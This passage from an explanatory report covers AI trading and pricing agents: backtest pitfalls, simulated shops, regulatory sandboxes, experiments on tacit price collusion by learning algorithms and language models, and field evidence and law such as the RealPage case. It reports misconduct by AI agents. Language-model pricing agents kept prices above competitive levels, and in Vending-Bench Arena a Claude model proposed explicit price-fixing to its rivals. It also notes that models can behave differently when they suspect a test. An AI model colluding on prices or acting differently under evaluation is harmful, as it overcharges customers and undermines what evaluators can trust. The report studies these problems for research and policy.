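Agents make this problem worse because they can try dozens of strategies before their owner sees any results. In *What survives honest evaluation*, Gencay (2026) built a system that records every attempt and uses the total to correct for luck. Two language models searched for strategies, with up to 100 candidates in a search, and none of the strategies they found passed the full set of tests. A deliberately planted strategy that used future prices passed the correction for luck, with a Sharpe ratio of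 35. The correction assumes that the data has no such leaks, so the developer has to prevent them separately. Gencay did this by letting the models build strategies only from approved components, none of which could use later prices.

The correction can also reject strategies that work. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), with 545 trials and 139 days of test data, the hurdle was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, which hardly any real strategy could reach. Most of those trials weren't complete strategies, so the hurdle may be too high. A developer can avoid most of the problem by choosing one strategy in advance and testing it on new data, because there are then no other attempts to correct for. This is a good reason to follow a backtest with paper trading.

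Developers can also choose the securities with hindsight. Wang's list of 56 large US companies, held in equal amounts, would have returned 40% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 17%. Much of that gap arose because the list contains companies that are large today, and nobody could have known in 2020 which companies those would be.

Luck also affects repeated runs of one agent. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. None of the 18 trading studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed documented an adequate way of dealing with both selection and random variation, though some may have done more than they reported.

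### Costs that paper trading leaves out

Small costs matter a great deal to an agent that trades often. Suppose a strategy earns 0.08% per round trip on paper, and slippage in the real market costs 0.05% on each purchase and each sale. The strategy then loses 0.02% per round trip. At 5x leverage, 300 round trips would more than triple the agent's money on paper but lose about a quarter of it in the real market.

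Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of one well-known trading agent in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. Xia and colleagues found explicit trading costs in only 47 of 80 studies. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) reports that the same strategy can also have materially different Sharpe ratios in different testing programs.

DX Research Group's second fleet traded mostly with pretend money, in accounts that omitted some of the costs of live trading. Barton and colleagues report that every order went through at the current market price, with no slippage, and that the accounts neither paid nor received funding. About 78% of the agents' positions were bets on rising prices, and traders who make such bets usually pay funding rather than receive it. The software also liquidated positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have, so real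 liquidations would have been more frequent. The fleet lost money even under these easy conditions, so it would probably have lost more in the real market. A profit would have been weaker evidence of how it would perform there.

Calculations from past prices can also make a remedy look more reliable than it is. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, though not enough to make the agents profitable. But when the agents used automatic exits, a software quota left 24 of 35 new positions without an exit during a 48-hour period, a fault that the calculation could not have revealed.

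*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran the same kind of test on 21 models for 50 trading days, using live prices and news, so no model could have read about the events beforehand. All 21 gained between 1.8% and 6.3% on US shares, but the S&P 500 also rose by about 5% over those weeks. On the prediction market Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, and the models' results in the two markets were almost uncorrelated. A deployer therefore can't rely on a paper test in one market to choose a model for another.

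The Polymarket results also show that paper trading doesn't always overstate live performance. The models lost 22% on average in paper trading, compared with 1.1% for those that Zhang and colleagues later tested there with real money. Zhang and colleagues tested different models in a different period, and let them choose from more markets than the ten that Yu and colleagues offered. The rules of a test may affect the result as much as whether the money is real.

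### Simulated markets that react to the agent

Yu and colleagues assume that an agent's orders don't move prices, which is reasonable for a small order in Nvidia shares but not for a large sale of a little-traded token. Wang includes a cost for price impact, calculated by multiplying the stock's daily volatility by the square root of the order's fraction of daily trading volume. If the price typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume costs an extra 0.2%. An order for a quarter of the volume would cost an extra 1%, although Wang's test doesn't allow orders that large.

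This makes the agent pay more, but the recorded prices continue as if it had never traded. Balch and colleagues compared this approach in 2019 with ABIDES, a simulator in which other programs can respond to the agent's orders. Such a simulator can show whether a big sale would set off further sales. The result depends on the rules researchers give the other programs, and several sets of rules may produce equally realistic prices but predict different responses to a new agent.

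Simulated markets may predict how groups of agents behave better than they predict profits. DX Research Group's play-money market foreshadowed the herding in its first live fleet. But Barton and colleagues say the play-money market was not evidence that agents could trade reliably with real money, because its currency was worthless.

### Faults that tests caught before launch

The best case for testing first comes from replays. Before launching its first fleet, DX Research Group collected 3,000 recorded situations and replayed them, changing only the agents' instructions. Prices, holdings and user settings stayed the same, so the group could attribute any change in behaviour to the wording. The replays and trial runs produced the 24 revisions that cut the share of sell decisions with invented rules from 57% to 3%.

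One revision dealt with a slider that users set from 1 to 5 to control how actively their agent traded. The instructions included percentages for how often to do nothing, and agents treated these rough guides as targets. As a result, agents traded less often at level 5 than at level 3 (8.3% of decisions, compared with 10.7%). Barton and colleagues replaced the percentages with comparisons, and the slider then worked as intended. It also worked with real money, where agents traded in 2.8% of decisions at the lowest setting and 16.8% at the highest.

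It is less clear whether the fix for invented selling rules still worked in the live run. Agents still made things up, but the company's figures for that period cover more than invented selling rules.

Backtests can also show how agents tend to behave. In Wang's test on 2020 market data with disguised names, the agents held 69% of their money in shares at the February peak and only 14% at the March low, then bought back late. Wang also found that a single instruction to hold 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's shareholdings by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons. A deployer can use a test like this to check whether an agent follows a rule before knowing whether the rule makes money.

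Replays are cheap enough to repeat often. Barton and colleagues spent about $204 to run 416 situations with Claude Fable 5, and about $8 with a Qwen model. But each situation is fixed, so a replay can't show how one bad trade leads to the next, and Barton and colleagues don't use replays to predict profits.

### Simulated shops and real ones

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The score is the final bank balance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with about $3,800, Gemini 3 Pro with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with about $8,000.

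Similar models did much worse in real businesses. The Stockholm café under Gemini and the Claude-run shop in San Francisco both lost money. Anthropic's office shop did better with Sonnet 4.5, though its procedures had also improved by then. So the best real result came from the shop whose model had the lowest of the three scores. These results show that a high score doesn't guarantee a profit, but three businesses are too few to conclude that the ranking is useless, especially since a café needs staff and fresh food and a vending machine doesn't.

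In the simulation, some suppliers overcharge or deliver late, and customers may demand refunds. But its customers don't work together to talk the agent into giving away its stock, as the newspaper reporters did. Andon Labs could now add customers who behave like the reporters, so a live trial can improve later simulations. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in any simulation is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

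### Tests under a regulator's supervision

Some regulators let firms try new products on real customers under supervision. In the regulatory sandbox that Britain's FCA opened in 2016, a firm can serve a limited number of customers for a limited time, often with a restricted licence. The FCA has since added two services for AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox offers computing power and data for early experiments without real customers. AI Live Testing is for firms ready to use a system with customers. Its first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. These firms get advice from the regulator but must still follow the ordinary rules.

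Singapore's financial regulator can relax particular rules during a sandbox trial. In return, the firm must tell customers that the service is in a sandbox and plan how to wind it up. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI, in finance and other fields. A firm that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage to other people.

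That liability matters for trading agents because most sandbox safeguards protect the firm's own customers. A trader on the other side of a test order doesn't know it's a test and hasn't agreed to take part.

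## Whether pricing agents learn to collude in experiments

In experiments, pricing agents often learn to keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody tells them to and they cannot communicate. The effect is strongest with two or three similar agents in a stable market. It usually shrinks when the agents have different aims, information or algorithms.

Sellers collude explicitly when they agree on a price, for instance by sending each other messages. They collude tacitly when, without any agreement or messages, each watches the others' prices and keeps its own high because the others would respond to a cut. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling tacit behavior collusion because people who collude have a secret agreement and usually know they are doing wrong. That is a fair objection to the term, but it doesn't change the high price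 buyers pay.

### Measuring how far prices rise

At the competitive price, no seller could earn more today by changing its own price while the others kept theirs. The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of all the shops would choose. Researchers measure where a market lies between the two with the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the sellers' actual profit, πᴺ is their profit at the competitive price and πᴹ is their profit at the monopoly price. It is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion.

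With demand curve A, q = 10 − p, suppose again that competition would hold the price at 3. The sellers would then earn 21 a day between them, compared with 25 at the monopoly price of 5. At a price of 4 they earn 24, so the profit gain is 0.75 although the price has risen only halfway to the monopoly price. Consumer surplus falls by 6.5 a day, more than twice the 3 a day that the sellers gain.

### How two simple algorithms keep prices high

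In the best-known experiment, from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two simulated sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. In each period, each seller chooses one of 15 prices between roughly 1.43 and 1.97.

Each seller uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores everything it learns in a table. The rows are the situations a seller can be in, which here are the 225 possible pairs of prices from the previous period. The columns are the 15 prices it can charge next. Each of the 3,375 entries estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

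new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

The learning rate α, here 0.15, sets how much weight the algorithm gives the latest result. The discount factor δ, here 0.95, sets how much weight it gives later profits. The last term lets the algorithm learn about retaliation. If a price cut earns a high profit today but leads to low profits afterwards, the algorithm lowers its estimate for the cut.

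The sellers start by choosing prices at random and gradually shift to charging the price with the highest estimate. In the main experiment, the chance of a random choice is 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

Once the sellers' behavior had stabilized, their profit gain averaged 0.85, and it stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period and tracked the other's response. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first seller's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

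Economists call this response to a price cut punishment, and nobody had programmed it. The algorithms gave up little profit with these strategies, and in about half of the sessions, each seller's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's. When the algorithms couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish a cut, they priced almost competitively.

The result also held under changes that should make collusion harder. The profit gain was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Random swings in demand reduced it to between 0.7 and 0.8. When another seller kept entering and leaving the market, the gain fell below 0.6 and punishments became mild.

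### What 850,000 periods would mean for customers

The sellers took 850,000 periods on average to settle with mid-range settings, and several million with extensive exploration. If a period is a day, 850,000 periods is more than 2,300 years. A shop that changed its price every five minutes would need about eight years.

Even that is optimistic for a shop, because demand in the main experiment isn't random, so one period is enough to measure exactly what a price earns. A real shop with as few customers as the Stockholm café would need weeks at each price. Its costs, products and rivals would also change over eight years.

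Customers would pay for much of this learning. Random prices in the experiment average about 1.70, well above the competitive price of 1.47, so buyers would be overcharged before either algorithm had learned anything. Collusion then gradually adds to the overcharge. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion began long before the algorithms settled.

A firm could do most of the learning in a simulation first. To test this, the team paired trained algorithms with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, since each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original time. Training in advance helps, but the algorithms still have to learn to collude with their actual rivals, at real customers' expense. In financial markets, where trades take fractions of a second, a million periods could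 pass within days.

### Prices can stay high because nobody tries a cut

Agents can also end up with high prices in a simpler way, by giving up on a lower price too soon. Suppose two shops sell identical mugs that cost $1, and customers always buy the cheaper one. Both shops charge $1.80 and share the customers equally, so each earns 40 cents per customer in the market. A shop that cut its price to $1.70 would win every customer and earn 70 cents. But one shop tried $1.70 early on, when its rival was charging $1.50, and sold nothing, so it recorded $1.70 as a bad price. If it never tries that price again, both shops stay at $1.80, even though neither would punish a cut.

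Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, favour this kind of explanation. In their simulations, algorithms operating batteries quickly learned to behave as if they were colluding. Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration could cause this without the algorithms being very sophisticated. They also show that a regulator might be able to prevent it by intervening while the algorithms are still learning.

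Both explanations can be right, depending on how the algorithms explore. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) studied two sellers of an identical product, with a cost of 1 and customers who would pay up to 2. The sellers had no memory, so they couldn't punish each other for price cuts. When they tried prices at random, they ended at about 1.07, the lowest profitable price available. Other sellers never chose at random. They started with inflated estimates of what every price would earn, and kept each price until its estimate fell below another's. They settled at much higher prices, although a seller could have earned more by cutting its price.

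Sellers that explored at random also ended up with high prices once they had a memory and gave enough weight to later profits. These sellers punished a forced price cut, while the memoryless ones didn't.

A regulator needs to know which explanation applies, because more exploration should help sellers discover a price cut they have overlooked but won't stop them from punishing a rival's cut. In the 2020 experiment, profit gains tended to be highest when the algorithms explored a lot and gave little weight to any single result.

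### What a limit on exploration might do to prices

An earnings floor, which protects the deployer, could therefore harm customers. Suppose both sellers in the 2020 experiment usually charge the monopoly price, and one of them has an agent that must earn at least 95% of what it has been earning at that price. At competitive prices, each seller would earn about a third less. If the agent cuts its price and the rival follows, the agent's earnings soon fall below the floor. The safety program then returns the agent to the old price, and the rival may well raise its price too. If it does, customers are back to paying the monopoly price. This follows from the arithmetic, but none of these teams tested such a floor.

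Some support comes from *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), which had seven standard learning algorithms compete in every possible pairing for ten million periods, selling an identical product. UCB, the rule that Conservative UCB builds on, was the worst for customers. Two copies of it kept the price 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed, probably because identical copies test the same prices at the same time, so neither learns what it would earn by charging less than the other.

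Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended with competitive prices, which is good evidence that learning algorithms do not always collude. But pairs that learned only from their own results took a median of about 600,000 periods to reach those prices, and customers often paid too much in the meantime.

### Trading algorithms that stop trading hard

Traders who know something about an asset's value face a similar temptation. If they all trade heavily on what they know, the price quickly reflects it and they earn less than if they all held back. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market with several informed traders that used Q-learning, other traders who bought and sold at random, and a market maker who set the price. The algorithms learned to hold back without communicating.

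In markets with little random trading and prices that reflect information poorly, the algorithms used punishment to collude. When the price moved much further than expected, which suggested that someone was trading heavily, they traded aggressively for a while and everyone's profits fell.

With a lot of random trading, a large price move no longer shows that anyone has cheated, so this method fails. The algorithms still traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a cautious order always earns 2, while an aggressive one earns 13 or loses 7 with equal probability, an average of 3. An algorithm that gives half the weight to its latest result starts with the correct estimate of 3 for the aggressive order. One loss lowers that estimate to −2, so the algorithm switches to the cautious order and stops collecting evidence about the aggressive one. If a win came first, the estimate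 would rise to 8, but the next loss would lower it to 0.5, which is still below 2.

An algorithm that gives each new result a weight of only 5% would need three losses in a row to make the same mistake. This is why Dou and colleagues found that, in these noisy markets, profits from holding back depended mainly on how quickly the algorithms forgot old results, and hardly at all on the exploration rate. These traders are therefore only partly like the sellers who never find the profitable cut, because they do try the better action but judge it on too little evidence.

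Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that under both mechanisms the algorithms end up avoiding aggressive trades, which benefits them in the long run. Other traders do worse, and prices become less informative. All the informed traders in the simulation used the same algorithm with the same settings, which makes it easier for them to avoid aggressive trades. In a presentation on later work with the same colleagues, Goldstein (2026) describes algorithms that plan ahead. They learned to push a price up together and then sell together, producing a bubble and a crash.

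### Language models collude faster

A language model starts with a good deal of knowledge about pricing, so it doesn't need hundreds of thousands of trials. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) first tested five models in a market with no competitor, and only GPT-4 reliably found the best price. They then ran two copies of GPT-4 for 300 periods in the market from the 2020 experiment.

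Each agent received up to 100 periods of data on both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. It also wrote notes to itself for the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. It wasn't told that its rival was a computer program.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, both of which asked the agent to explore many strategies. In the cautious version, they warned the agent that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the bolder version, they invited "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" and added that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. With the bolder version, prices averaged 1.69 and the profit gain was about 0.55. With the cautious version, prices were much higher,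 sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

This fits the idea that discouraging exploration keeps prices high, but doesn't prove it, because the bolder instructions also mention undercutting. When Fish and colleagues asked the agents, they said in all 20 trials that lower prices increase sales, but a reminder may still have changed what they did.

Newer models are still prone to this. In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the cautious instructions. Prices averaged 1.79 and the profit gain was about 0.43, which is well below GPT-4's result with the same instructions but still costly for buyers. A similar experiment with auctions suggests that buying agents can also keep prices low at sellers' expense. Two agents competing for an item each kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when their instructions stressed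 that low bids cost less, and less than 1% when the instructions stressed that high bids win.

### Whether the models really punish price cuts

The agents sometimes wrote in their notes that they should avoid starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in their runs and replaced an agent's notes with such a warning. The agent then charged about 0.04 more on average. A note recommending undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

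But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the notes mentioned a price war, so reading a model's stated reasoning is not enough to detect collusion.

The evidence that the agents actually punish price cuts is weaker than for Q-learning. When one agent's price was 0.10 lower, the other's next price was on average about 0.01 lower under the cautious instructions and 0.002 lower under the bolder ones. A response that small would hardly make a cut unprofitable, since in this market a seller that goes from 1.78 to 1.70 while its rival stays at 1.78 earns about 7% more in that period. The agents may partly have been avoiding a price war that would not have happened, though the averages could hide a stronger response to a large cut.

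A contest between agents given the two different sets of instructions supports this reading. The agent with the bolder instructions charged less and earned more than its cautious rival. Both prices stayed above the competitive level, but the cautious agent charged less than it did against a copy of itself. A deployer facing a cautious rival would therefore have good reason to choose the bolder instructions, and customers would benefit.

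### What happens when sellers differ

Sceptics point out that most of these markets have two sellers, steady demand and identical algorithms. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several of these conditions with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit and "short-sighted" agents to maximise short-term profit.

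| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
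| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The sceptics are right about much of this. Collusion nearly disappeared with five sellers, and most differences between two sellers cut the price rise by at least half. The odd result for three sellers may come partly from the benchmark, since the competitive price is normally lower when there are more sellers.

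Using models of different sizes didn't keep prices down. The larger model led with a high price and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to settle. A regulator therefore can't count on variety among suppliers' models to prevent high prices. Differences in aims and information mattered more, but these may be small when competing shops buy the same pricing service and use its default instructions.

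The aims also have to differ a lot to affect prices. When Fish and colleagues told both agents to maximise profit over many periods but to prefer early profits to late ones, prices hardly changed.

The software around the model can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues reproduced the high prices with agents set up like those in Fish and colleagues' experiment. These agents saw the individual prices from recent periods and chose a new price each period. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, set the probabilities that a program used to pick prices. When two of these agents competed, they moved towards competitive prices. When the team paired agents with different designs, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

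Experiments that look only at prices may also miss other ways of avoiding competition. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on how to govern such agents, describes an earlier study in which firms run by language models sold several products and came to specialise in different ones without exchanging messages. The paper also cites work in which a platform and its sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents.

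Only data from real markets, such as petrol, online retail and rented housing, can show how common such behaviour is outside simulations.

### Remedies tried in simulation

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) first repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. With the cautious instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the bolder instructions, the average price was below the competitive level.

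Garra then tested three remedies. Adding a warning to the agents' instructions lowered prices but left some of the overcharge. Deducting the damages a seller could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level, even with the cautious instructions. Adding a seller that set prices at random had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for a market that includes such a seller.

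The last two would be hard to copy in a real market. A regulator would have to estimate the competitive price to calculate damages, whereas a researcher can compute it in a simulated market. Someone would also have to pay for a seller that prices at random. The warning costs almost nothing, and Keppo and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. A deployer could sensibly include such a warning, as long as it also checks the resulting prices.

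### When agents can send messages

None of the pricing experiments above let sellers communicate. Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs' competitive version of its simulated vending business, lets sellers email each other. Fish and colleagues cite it as a case in which language models used such emails to collude, and suggest that collusion could be worse in real markets than in their own experiment.

Andon Labs described the case in a February 2026 post on Claude Opus 4.6. The model proposed common prices to its three competitors, $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, and they agreed. This was explicit price-fixing, which competition law treats far more harshly than tacit collusion. Nothing in the model's instructions suggested this, but it had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and no real customer could be hurt. The case shows that a model can propose a cartel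 on its own initiative, but not how often models do so or how long their agreements last once one of them could earn more by breaking them.

Explicit agreements are easier to prevent than tacit ones, because emails leave a record and a deployer can block an agent from writing to competitors. Blocking messages wouldn't have changed anything in the other pricing experiments, where the agents knew nothing about each other except their prices.

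## Whether pricing algorithms have raised prices in real markets, and what the law forbids

Field studies have found that pricing software raised prices in some markets, but much of that software follows fixed rules or pools data from rival sellers. The best evidence that software learned by itself to keep prices high is indirect and comes from German petrol stations. Competition law deals much more easily with rivals who share data or a software supplier than with agents that learn separately.

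### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database within a minute. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used this data to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In areas with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

Stations don't announce what software they use, so Assad and colleagues had to infer it. In a 2021 version of the paper, they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017. A well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons, so the team predicted each station's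 adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted.

Margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, where two stations shared a postcode and both adopted pricing software. That is €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. Average margins didn't change when only one of the two adopted it, or at stations with no competitor in their postcode. This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, because software that merely predicted costs or demand better should have helped stations without competitors too.

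Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, which fits learning by trial and error. The stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

However, nobody outside the suppliers knows how the software learned. One supplier, a2i Systems, had published a description of a neural network that predicts the results of different prices, with no mention of deliberate experiments. The company also told the team that it had never operated in Germany. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two members of the team, adds that the data don't show whether neighbouring stations used the same program. If they did, the program may have coordinated their prices without either station's software having to learn anything about the other.

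### Fixed rules and fast repricing online

Many sellers on Amazon use simpler software. A seller might set it to charge one cent less than the cheapest rival, but never less than $8. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* draws on the records of a company that supplies such tools, so the users are known rather than inferred. Sellers who started using the tools cut their prices by 17% on average, and market prices fell by nearly 10%.

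The suppliers then developed "resetting" rules to escape these price wars. When the price reaches the seller's minimum, the program raises it sharply so that rivals might follow, and then the undercutting starts again. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted such a rule. If one market went through both changes, a $10 product would drop to $9.03 and then rise to $10.06. Resetting was still fairly rare in the data. People designed these rules, so this is evidence that simple software can raise prices, but not that agents discover how to do so.

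Prices can also rise without any collusion. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers, and inferred the use of algorithms from the timing of price changes. Two retailers changed prices within the hour, one daily, and two early every Sunday. For the same products, they found that the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

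Brown and MacKay attribute the 30% price gap between slow and fast retailers to how often each can change its prices. A retailer that can change its price only on Sundays knows that a fast rival will undercut it within the hour, so a price cut wins it few customers. It keeps its price high, and the fast retailer can then charge more too while staying cheaper. In their model, average prices are 5% higher than they would be if all five retailers set prices at the same time. The 30% gap is weaker evidence, because the slow retailers may also differ in delivery or in the customers they attract.

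Pricing software may even lower prices where sellers also bid for advertising. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) argues that learning agents can coordinate on low advertising bids, which reduces sellers' costs and lets them charge less. In its Amazon data, heavier use of algorithms goes with lower prices for products that take shoppers more effort to compare. This correlation supports the explanation but does not prove it.

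### Software that sets rents

The strongest recent study, Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026), covers US apartments, where rival landlords gave their data to the same software company. They drew on industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to identify which management companies used rent-setting software, and combined this with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used such software.

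The software had some benefits for renters. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used it charged less and had fewer empty flats than similar buildings. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty flats. The software may have responded faster to the market, or it may have helped landlords coordinate.

To tell these apart, Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods. Where more nearby buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats, but use of a competing program nearby had no clear effect. A model of renters' choices also fitted the data better under the assumption that users of the same program maximised their joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that this coordination added $25 a month to the average rent of 4.2 million homes in 2019. That comes to about $1.3 billion a year, though their own annual total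 is $1.5 billion. They had no access to the algorithms and do not say whether the landlords broke the law.

White House economists had published a much higher estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). They put the cost of coordination at $70 a month per home and $3.8 billion in 2023, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. A PYMNTS article gives a reason the lower figure is plausible. A nearly full building has no room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so the two hardly compete, and coordinating adds little to rents.

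Sharing data can also change rents without collusion, because landlords who know more about demand will set different prices even if each acts alone. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a method to separate this effect from that of collusion (*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, 2026).

No comparable field study exists for language models that set prices. Keppo and colleagues point out that companies began using them too recently to produce enough public data. Delta Air Lines, for example, has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

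### Why high prices alone aren't illegal

The main US law against collusion, section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination that still requires some contact between firms. A petrol station owner who sees a rival's price and decides to match it breaks neither law, and a ban on such matching would require the owner to ignore a price that every driver can see.

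Clark and Ershov add that authorities look for communication between firms because they find it hard to prove that a high price results from collusion and not from high costs or strong demand. Two sellers whose agents separately learn not to undercut each other have not communicated, so independently adopting such an agent is lawful in most countries.

The law does apply when firms use software to carry out an agreement. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, an online poster seller that had agreed with a rival that neither would undercut the other on Amazon. Both had set their repricing software to do this. Sharing a supplier can also create liability. In *Eturas*, decided the same year, a booking system shared by travel agencies had announced a cap on discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message and did not object could be presumed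 to have colluded. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission also warns firms against exchanging sensitive information through a shared pricing tool.

No competition authority appears to have brought a case over agents that learned to keep prices high by themselves, but officials have considered the possibility. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior US Justice Department official who warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Clark and Ershov report that a British expert panel said in 2019 that the law might have to change if more evidence appeared. Germany's Monopolies Commission suggested in 2018 that firms caught breaking competition law might have to prove that their algorithms hadn't contributed.

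Pricing tools openly advertised as a way to avoid competition may still be legal. The Sling notes that some Amazon repricing tools promise to "avoid price wars" but do not obviously share sellers' private data, so the legal arguments used against rent-setting software may not apply to them.

### The RealPage case

RealPage, a Texas company, sells the leading rent-setting software. Starting in late 2022, renters sued it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, claiming the software helped landlords collude. The US Justice Department sued in August 2024, and ten states joined its case.

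RealPage and the Justice Department agreed to settle in November 2025. Under the proposed terms, the software may calculate a landlord's rents only from that landlord's own data and public information, as Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* explains. RealPage may still train the software on competing landlords' private data once it is at least 12 months old. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competing users' prices, according to WRE News' *RealPage Reaches Settlement with DOJ Over Rent Collusion Case*. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. The terms would last seven years, or four if the department decides it no longer needs to supervise the company, Reed Smith reports.

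Some lawyers doubt that this will change much. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* says landlords can carry on mostly as before. That may understate the effect, since the ban on rivals' current data addresses the government's central complaint. But a model trained on last year's private data could still have learned how far landlords in general can raise rents together.

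In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million between renters and the companies they had sued (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). An overcharge of $25 a month on 4.2 million homes would reach that sum in about three and a half months. The comparison is rough, because the settlements do not cover all those homes, but it suggests that the payments recover only a small part of what renters lost.

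Some government claims continue. A judge ruled that the attorneys general of Washington, DC and four states can seek fines and court orders but not damages for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. Because the main cases settled, it remains unclear how a court would have ruled on the software itself.

### New state laws

California and New York passed laws on pricing software in October 2025. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms" in all industries, meaning those that two or more firms use and that rely on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bars firms from using or supplying such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. It also reduces what a plaintiff has to allege at the start of a case.

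New York's law covers only housing but goes further. It forbids landlords, even those who have never spoken to a rival, to set rents on the advice of software that combines data from several owners, if they know that it does so or recklessly ignore the fact.

More than half of US states have introduced bills on rent algorithms, according to Melville (2025), and Fortune (2025) reports bans in a growing number of cities, including Philadelphia and Seattle. Neither state law clearly covers two shops whose separate agents learn to keep prices high. If both shops bought the same agent and it used each shop's posted prices to set the other's, the agent might count as a common pricing algorithm in California, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

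### Price tests on individual customers

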